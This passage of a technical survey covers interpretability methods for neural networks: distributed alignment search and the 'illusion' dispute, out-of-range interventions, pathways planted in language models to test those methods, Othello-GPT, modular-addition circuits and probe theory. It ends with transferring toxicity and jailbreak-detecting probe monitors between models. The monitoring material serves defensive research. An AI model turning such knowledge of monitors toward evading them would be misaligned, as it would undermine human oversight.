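A description of what a network stores can be wrong even when its IIA is 100%. Geiger and colleagues also tested a BERT model that decides whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of layer 9 that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second". But a second search within that part found a smaller part that held the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT was apparently storing the two words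 there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, so that network does seem to store the comparison itself.

DAS is also trained, so it could produce effects of its own. On an untrained network that performed at chance on the equality task, DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was far larger than the input. Powerful nonlinear maps make this problem much worse.

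### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues argue that a swap along a learned direction can give the predicted answer by a route the network does not normally use. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, so the output is always x. The third value carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because it does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

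Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), because the readings are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would also give 5, but this patch leaves the third value unchanged. The output changes because the disconnected first value differs between the inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the dormant second value, which affects the output.

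They report the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives some milk to someone, and it must complete the sentence with "Mary". It relies on a signal about which name came first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal, and heads in later layers read it. They used DAS to find two directions for the signal, one in the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and one in the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name (in log odds) and how often it switched the answer.

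| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without the disconnected part, but the direction in the MLP does not. Copying all the MLP neurons even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions to be common in MLP layers. This layer's output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions to zero, so activations can change along many directions without affecting the layer's output.

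Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, made three main objections:

- **The test rejects good directions.** In the toy network, the direction of the third value is the genuine one. But part of it lies in the space that the output weights ignore, and without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.
- **The search found nothing in the MLP.** They read a switch rate of about 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. A change in log odds can look large when the answer never changes: if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half.
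- **The evidence on factual recall is weak.** Makelov and colleagues had also found misleading directions that change "Paris" to "Rome", but they trained each one on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return the source's answer.

The first objection shows that removing the disconnected part is not a decisive test. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in the toy network artificial, since rotating its hidden layer would swap the roles of the genuine and misleading directions. The second objection is less convincing. As they point out, circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

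The failure of the full MLP patch is harder to dismiss, but it has two possible descriptions. Either the learned direction activates a dormant pathway, or the MLP contains two signals about the names that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues treat these descriptions as mathematically equivalent. They prefer the first because they find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain signals that cancel perfectly. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and think such directions reflect how the network works. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as the network's own mechanism, and a more accurate swap would not settle that.

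### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask in *Whose Effect Is It?* why learned directions often change the output more than copying the entire state does. On one benchmark, DAS's median score is two to three times that of a whole-state patch. They prove that the effects of a state's orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state changes the output in the opposite direction.

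In one example, a small model reads a film review and has to choose between "great" and "terrible". Copying in its entire final state from a run on another review changes the log odds by exactly as much as replacing the review. Copying only the component along one direction learned by DAS changes them three times as much, so the rest of the state must change them in the opposite direction by about twice the effect of replacing the review.

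Most of this excess comes from the usual objective for training DAS, cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the effect grows. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned effect with a whole-state patch at the same place, which involves no training. By that standard, even the good direction in GPT-2's residual stream has an inflated effect, at 140.7% against 123.6%. The problem can be invisible in IIA, which counts only whether the answer changed and not by how much.

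### Activations outside the normal range

A patch can also combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The researchers prove that making every possible swap of this kind produces some points outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured departures from the normal range in practice, for DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

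Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates something that is normally inactive. In one worked example, a three-neuron network scores 0 for inputs of class B and above 0 for class A. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B activation raises its score to 0.5, as intended, but the whole 0.5 comes from a neuron that is inactive for every natural input of either class.

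Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a term to the DAS objective that pulls swapped activations towards natural ones with the same values of the variables. In a separate synthetic test, they trained one alignment with only the usual objective and another with only a version of the new term. A measure of divergence was 0.032 with the usual objective and 0.007 with the new term, with no loss of IIA. They caution that lower divergence does not rule out hidden pathways.

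Liu and Chen (2026) support that caution in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* with an experiment in which they knew the right answer. They planted extra pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an unusual internal state could activate them. By switching a pathway off, Liu and Chen could tell whether an intervention had depended on it.

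DAS often found the planted pathways. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those pathways. For subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% in one GPT-2 test to 76% in one test of the largest model. Distance from natural activations did not help identify the false successes on the pronoun task, where they tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

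Liu and Chen used a better check on later layers. They forced every neuron there to stay within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. They then looked for the same problem in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. But when they barred DAS from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B did. Without a planted pathway, though, nobody can confirm that those successes used the wrong mechanism.

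This is reassuring only about the most visible kind of hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept each neuron within its normal range and made only the combination of values unusual, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes.

### What each intervention supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three kinds, using a ladder from the study of causation. For a model that refuses harmful requests, an associational claim is that some activation correlates with refusal. An interventional claim is that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is that the model would have refused a particular request if the activation had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. Even a successful intervention shows only that changing the activation affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does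 not show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new attacks.

Applied to the methods above, this gives:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating units lowers performance | The output depends on these units for the tested inputs | Which property they carry |
| Projecting out a property lowers performance | The output depends on something along the removed directions | Whether it is the named property or a correlated one |
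| Patching a whole state changes the answer | The state carries something that matters for the difference between the two inputs | Which part of the state, and which property |
| Swapping a learned direction gives high IIA | Someone can control the output through this direction as the algorithm predicts | Whether the network relies on this direction when nobody intervenes |

Interventions can therefore establish whether changing a particular internal state changes what the network does, which no probe can do. They can also rule out specific proposals, as when swapping H₁ failed in the two-neuron network. Showing that the network itself uses the property takes more evidence. The swapped values should be ones that occur naturally, the effect should not exceed that of copying the whole state, and the inputs should separate the property from others that usually occur with it. Even then, the conclusion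 covers only the inputs that the researchers tried.

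## Disputes that better tools settled: game boards, circles and arithmetic

Some disputes about what a network encodes have ended, or at least narrowed, because the rival accounts predicted different results and researchers found a way to test them. The best-known dispute is about a network that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello. Others are about networks that do arithmetic with days, months, whole numbers or rearrangements of objects.

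### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, and it had to predict the next one. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

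Li and colleagues then asked whether the network keeps track of the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on a random network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, so the team concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels instead of the probe. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

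| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The reason is the two-bit problem described earlier, in which no linear rule can tell whether a differs from b. Black normally moves on odd-numbered turns, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. A linear probe can't combine whose disc it is with whether the turn is odd or even, even if the network stores both. The nonlinear probe could, so it was computing part of the answer itself. An accuracy of 75% is roughly what a probe would get by identifying the empty squares, about half the board, and guessing the colour of the rest.

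Both groups also edited the network's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them until their nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues instead added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer, and the average was 0.10 errors. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, it was 0.02.

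The two edits change colours about equally well, so this result doesn't favour either description. The case for the relative labels is that a linear probe can read them and that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues add that what counts as a linear representation may depend on the observer. A neuron whose value is the square of a distance represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly.

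A probe might also reach high accuracy from the list of moves, without any tracking of the board. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training predictors on simple facts about the moves, such as who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but leaving out all flips. Without access to the network's activations, these predictors got 80% of squares right with the colour labels and 81% with the relative ones. The linear colour probe scored only 74% in this test, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for relative labels scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the simple predictor and a perfect score.

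The result doesn't depend on the original architecture. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the test with seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also concludes that they learn the board's layout.

### A model of the board or a collection of local rules

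A second dispute is about how Othello-GPT computes the board state and the legal moves. It could apply one general procedure everywhere or use many separate rules that each cover a few squares.

There is good evidence that OthelloGPT uses local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in layer 1. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network must correct it.

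Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. To test whether the rules matter to the network's predictions, the researchers chose two different patterns that make the same square a legal move, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons that the trees linked to the first pattern. Excluding squares near the centre, they found that the network's probability for the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern, but only 0.76% of positions with the second.

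The rules are therefore specific, but they are only part of the mechanism, since the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of the positions with the first pattern. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and don't follow rules of this kind. Many of the rules in layers 5 and 6 take the board state as input. A network can represent the board and still use local rules to build and read that representation.

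Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often settles on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. Perhaps it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. But editing the network's internal board still changed its late-game moves as intended, with 0.112 errors per position compared with 1.988 without the edit.

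Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that Othello-GPT represents squares less accurately when they do not affect which moves are legal next. They attribute this to training, because learning to predict the next move directly improves the representation only of squares that matter for that move. The other squares improve indirectly, either because later predictions draw on the same activation or because the network uses the same weights at every turn. They estimated that the direct effect was clearly positive for squares that matter (a 95% interval of 2.85 to 12.38, in arbitrary units) but could have been zero for the others (−4.69 to 2.74).

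### What the network learns from

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for a model of the board without looking at activations. Their *inductive-bias probe* measures how a trained network generalises when it has to learn something new:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on a small number of games labelled in this way.
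3. Record the labels it predicts for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of games.

If the network generalises from the board, two different games that reach the same board should get the same label, and games that reach different boards should often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative.

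| Network | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer, starting from random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba, starting from random weights | 0.303 | 0.929 |

Training on Othello did not help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The same training made Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, better at the first task but not the second. All the trained networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right.

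They found a larger gap in a transformer trained on the orbits of simulated planets. The model predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravity. In one, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

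These results don't contradict the linear probes, because a network could pass the probing and intervention tests and still fail the inductive-bias probe. The Othello probes recover the board from the activations, and the interventions show that changing the encoded board changes the network's moves. The inductive-bias probe tests whether the network relies on the board when it learns a new task, and this extra training also changes the network's weights.

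The answer also depends on the training data. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, discuss an earlier study of an Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. That network sometimes predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues found that this second network gives illegal moves a low total probability, though it rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. (The 0.01% reported by Li and colleagues counts only the network's top choice.)

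### Days and months on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found a separate direction for each kind of square. Some researchers have gone further and proposed that every feature in a language model is a single direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues challenged this in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension, and found that both models place the days of the week around one circle and the months of the year around another.

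Suppose that Monday is at 0° and each day is 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° further round. The coordinates of day d are

(cos 51.4°d, sin 51.4°d)

Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone can't distinguish them. Two numbers could also describe two unrelated features stored side by side, so Engels and colleagues count a feature as irreducible only if it can't be split into parts that are independent or that never occur together. The circle passes this test. Its coordinates aren't independent, since their squares always add up to 1, and both are usually nonzero at once.

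To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, so having them is not enough to do the arithmetic.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to another point on the circle. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole activation, as expected if the model computes with the circle. The result also avoids the problem of learned directions that have a larger effect than the whole activation. Swapping one day for another can't by itself distinguish a circle from seven unrelated points, so they also examined whether the feature varies continuously between days.

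The experiment is evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against the weaker claim that features are linear, because a circle lies in a plane and two linear readings are enough to locate a point on it.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Counting forward from a day of the week is modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 9 gives 5 instead of 17. Small networks trained on sums like this also place numbers on circles, but researchers have found two different ways that networks use the circles.

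Nanda and other colleagues described the "clock" algorithm in 2023. Let each hour be 30°. Then 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.50, −0.87), and 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1). The network multiplies these coordinates together to add the angles:

cos(240° + 270°) = (−0.50)(0) − (−0.87)(−1) = −0.87

sin(240° + 270°) = (−0.87)(0) + (−0.50)(−1) = 0.50

This is the point at 150°, which represents 5. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(510° − 30°c). The score is 1 for 5, 0.87 for the neighbouring answers 4 and 6, and −1 for 11, on the opposite side of the circle.

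*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a second algorithm, which works inside the circle. The network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

((−0.50 + 0)/2, (−0.87 − 1)/2) = (−0.25, −0.93)

The average is at 255°, halfway between the inputs, and its distance from the centre is cos 15° = 0.97. Doubling the angle gives 510°, or 150°, which is again 5. Doubling is necessary because different pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 2 + 3 is also 5, but its average is at 75°, which also doubles to 150°.

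The two algorithms can be told apart by their scores. If k is the angle for one step, then, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the scores are

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c))

The pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Two sums with the same answer show the difference:

| Sum | Distance between inputs | Clock score for 5 | Pizza score for 5 |
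|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |

If the inputs are exactly opposite, such as 8 and 2, their average is at the centre, so the pizza score is 0 for every answer. Networks handle this by using several circles with different step sizes. With 60° per step, for example, 8 and 2 fall on the same point.

Real networks learn both algorithms, and a network's design affects which one it learns. The clock requires multiplying the inputs, while the pizza requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. Small transformers with fixed attention, which always mix the two inputs in the same proportions, learn the pizza. *The Clock and the Pizza* also reports networks that run several algorithms in parallel. The clock therefore correctly describes only some of the networks that learned the task.

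This left a gap in the account of the pizza, because researchers had confirmed that the feed-forward layer doubles the angle only by trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how it does so: the neurons approximate an integral. Suppose that the average has length r and angle θ, and that a neuron with preferred angle φ outputs ReLU(r cos(θ − φ)). The next weights multiply this output by cos 2φ and add up the results. If there are many neurons with preferred angles spread evenly round the circle, the sum approximates

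∫ ReLU(r cos(θ − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) r cos 2θ

which contains the doubled angle. Using sin 2φ in the same way gives the other coordinate.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. The networks add modulo 59, which is prime, so it can't be factored the way 15 can into 3 and 5. But one group of neurons in a pizza network goes through 15 cycles over the 59 numbers, or one every 3.93 numbers. A neuron that responds strongly to one number therefore also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, much as if it were detecting a remainder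 after division by 4. Other groups have different cycles, and together the groups single out one answer. The same pattern appears in a clock network.

The earlier distinction still holds despite this unification, because the two kinds of network give different scores to 8 + 9 and 11 + 6. Whether they run "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail the description is meant to cover.

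### Multiplying rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Combining rearrangements a and b means applying b first, then a. A network that learns this operation has to predict the result for each of 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network computes ρ(ab) and scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the right answer. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, and for a rotation by an angle x the sum is 2 cos x.

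Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, which studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six cards. They found neurons that sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets. One coset contains every rearrangement that moves the card in position 5 to position 3. If b does that, and a moves the card in position 3 to position 1, then ab moves the card in position 5 to position 1. With enough facts of this kind, the network can compute the answer without multiplying general matrices.

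The two accounts are closely related, which helps explain why similar evidence seemed to support both. Let ρ(g) be the 5 × 5 table with a 1 in row i and column j if g moves the card in position j to position i, and a 0 otherwise. Each entry then records whether g belongs to a particular coset, and combining these facts is the same as multiplying the tables. So a network whose weights match a matrix representation need not be doing general matrix multiplication.

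In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues proposed a more complete account that combined parts of both earlier ones, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They tested it by using it to prove how accurate trained networks are. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should allow such a proof without running all 14,400 pairs. For rearrangements of five objects, their proofs took about a third of the time of checking every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Proofs based on the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, a weak guarantee could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the proof loses too much detail.

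In a similar dispute elsewhere in the field, two papers reached conflicting conclusions about one behaviour and a third found both partly correct, according to a call for auditing standards cited in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026).

### Why these disputes could end

In each case the researchers knew the right answer to the task. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so Garg knew that a perfect probe would score 100%. Garg couldn't know this for the other examples, such as probes that predict the location of a place from a language model's activations. For places in New York City, a probe on the largest Llama-2 model had an R² of 0.36. A predictor that used only the spelling of the names reached 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. We therefore can't tell from the probe's score whether the model has a map of the city or just uses borough names and street numbers.

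Researchers could also inspect the networks directly, and most were small. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, and the arithmetic networks have so few possible inputs that researchers can try them all. Researchers can also train new copies with one thing changed, such as the attention in the modular addition networks. The language models with circular features are much larger, but their weights are public, and Engels and colleagues tested them on narrow tasks with 49 or 144 questions.

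Finally, the competing hypotheses were precise. "Clock" and "pizza" each come with a formula, and the two formulas make different predictions for particular sums. The claim that Othello-GPT has a "world model" is less precise, and people still disagree about it. A linear probe, a search for rule-like neurons and an inductive-bias probe each test a different version of the claim, so a network can pass one test and fail another without anyone having made a mistake.

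## What belongs to the representation and what to its coordinates

Researchers could tell clock and pizza networks apart because the two give different scores to the same sums. But two networks can also give identical scores for every input while their activations differ. The difference may lie only in the coordinates, the axes used to describe each network's activations. This matters most for the second of the five claims, that a network stores a property in a particular form or unit.

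### The same scores from different activations

Suppose a network's last layer produces the activation (2, 3). The readout, the table of weights that turns this activation into output scores, has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The scores are

1·2 + 0·3 = 2 and 1·2 + 1·3 = 5

A second network adds the second number to the first, so its activation is (5, 3). Its readout has rows (1, −1) and (1, 0), and the scores are

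1·5 − 1·3 = 2 and 1·5 + 0·3 = 5

This works for every input. Whenever the first network holds (h₁, h₂), the second holds (h₁ + h₂, h₂), and its readout compensates.

Suppose the first score measures some property X. In the first network, the first coordinate equals that score, so "the first coordinate encodes X" is true. In the second network, the statement is false, because the first coordinate equals the *other* score and reading X takes both coordinates. Anyone who can see the activations can check the statement for either network, but it describes how that network arranges its numbers, which doesn't affect its outputs. "A linear probe can read X" is true of both networks, with weights (1, 0) in the first and (1, −1) in the second.

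Interventions can depend on the coordinates too:

| Edit | First network | Scores | Second network | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 2, 5 | (5, 3) | 2, 5 |
| Set the first coordinate to zero | (0, 3) | 0, 3 | (0, 3) | −3, 0 |
| Project out the direction that reads X | (0, 3) | 0, 3 | (4, 4) | 0, 4 |

The last edit, projection, is the one researchers use to remove a property. It sets the first score to zero in both networks, but it also changes the second score by a different amount in each. The amounts differ because projection leaves unchanged everything at right angles to the chosen direction, and this change of coordinates doesn't preserve right angles. A rotation would preserve them, so the two results would agree.

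### The linear-head theorem

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that at the last layer, differences of this kind are the only ones possible. Let h(x) be the d numbers that one network holds there for input x, and let Λ be its readout. A second network holds h\*(x), also d numbers, and has readout Λ\*. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The scores agree, so Λ\*h\*(x) = Λh(x) for every input x.
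- The activations h(x) span all d dimensions.
- Each readout has d linearly independent rows.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that

h\*(x) = G h(x) and Λ\* = ΛG⁻¹

In the example, G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The proof takes three steps:

1. Choose d independent rows of Λ and stack them into a square matrix L. Stack the same rows of Λ\* into V. These are independent as well. If some combination of them were zero, the same combination of scores would be zero for every input, and since the activations span the space, the rows of L would not be independent.
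2. Equal scores mean that V h\*(x) = L h(x), so h\*(x) = V⁻¹L h(x). Call this matrix G.
3. It follows that Λ\*G h(x) = Λh(x) for every x. Because the activations span the space, Λ\*G = Λ.

If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the activations can differ by a shift too, so h\*(x) = Gh(x) + b, which is called an affine change. The conclusion about activations still holds for language models, even though they turn scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Earlier versions of the theorem covered such models, and *All or None* (2024) drops the requirement that both networks use the same number of dimensions.

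Real models never agree exactly, but Lee and Kondor show that if the average squared difference between the two sets of scores is at most ε², a linear map matches the activations with an average squared error of at most ε²/σ². σ measures the second readout's weakest response to any direction.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have nearly equal output probabilities without having similar representations. It constructs two models that choose the same answer for every input but differ in which answers are neighbours. As the readout weights grow, both models assign almost all probability to their chosen answers, so their probabilities converge. But each model's activations stay fixed, and no linear map connects the two sets. Nielsen and colleagues also found very different representations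 in some image classifiers that performed about equally well. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about two models that merely give similar answers.

The result also covers only the last layer, because the proof needs a purely linear step between activation and score. For example, an earlier layer of one network might store x, while the same layer of another stores ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The difference between these two values is x, so later layers can compute the same outputs. But their sum is |x|, which a linear probe can read from the second network and not from the first. Lee and Kondor leave open which changes are possible in the middle layers, and suggest that they may be richer than affine changes or hold only approximately.

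### Probes that don't depend on the coordinates

If the coordinates are arbitrary, a type of probe should be able to find the same properties in all of them. Lee and Kondor consider families of continuous scoring functions where each family consists of all the weighted sums of a finite list of functions, and any affine change of coordinates keeps every member in the family. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, each such family consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. The degree is 1 for linear probes and 2 for quadratic probes.

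With a single coordinate x, replacing x with 2x + 1 turns x² into 4x² + 4x + 1, which is still quadratic. But shifting ReLU(x) produces ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2) and so on, and no finite list of functions can be linearly combined to give them all. Shifting eˣ only multiplies it by a constant, since eˣ⁺ᵃ = eᵃeˣ, but stretching it produces e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, which no finite list can generate either.

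The theorem gives linear probes a better justification than convenience, but it doesn't settle how strong a probe should be, because it doesn't fix the degree. It also doesn't show that MLP probes depend on coordinates. An MLP with ten hidden units still has ten hidden units after a change of coordinates, because its first layer of weights can absorb the change. The theorem excludes these probes only because the sum of two of them may need twenty hidden units.

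Probes limited to a few coordinates, or a few products of coordinates, fail when the coordinates change. Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic probe to synthetic data, changed the coordinates in 20 random ways and used algebra to convert the probe to each new set. Its scores stayed the same to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to the 50 products that worked best in the original coordinates did far worse after the change than a constant guess, with an R² of −18.3.

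They then tested quadratic probes on whether a subject and a verb agree in number. This is the two-bit problem again, since the probe has to tell whether two properties match. They trained 30 linear probes on single words in three Pythia models, collected the 60 scores for a subject and a verb, and trained a final probe on those scores. The best kind was a rank-1 quadratic, which multiplies two linear readings and adds a linear part:

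(u·s + a)(v·s + b) + w·s + c

| Model | Linear (AUROC) | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain over linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The full quadratic probe has 1,891 coefficients and overfits, scoring at least 0.995 on its training data. The rank-1 probe needs fewer than 200. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the model had never compared them. The gain shows that the grammatical number of both words is available and that the rank-1 probe is good at comparing them, but it is not evidence that Pythia computes agreement this way.

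### The part of an activation that probes can see

Some changes in an activation leave every reading from a set of linear probes unchanged. In the first network of the example, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives 2 for both (2, 3) and (2, 7). In the second network, the matching probe gives 2 for both (5, 3) and (9, 7), which are the same two states in the new coordinates. If we treat activations as equal whenever every probe gives them the same reading, we get what Lee and Kondor call the probe-visible quotient, which keeps only the differences that the probes detect.

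They prove that if two sets of probes on two models produce the same family of readings, the visible parts of the models match through a unique linear map. The models can have different numbers of dimensions, and the activations can come from any layer. This suggests a way to move a monitor, such as a probe that flags toxic text, from one model to another without labelling new examples:

1. Train a set of probes on the first model, and find the directions that they can see.
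2. Run both models on the same unlabelled texts.
3. Fit a linear map from the second model's activations to the visible part of the first model's.
4. Apply the original probes to the result.

Lee and Kondor moved 11 probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. As a control, they also moved the probes to a model with random weights.

| Monitor | Qwen, original (AUROC) | Mistral, transferred | Random weights |
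|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
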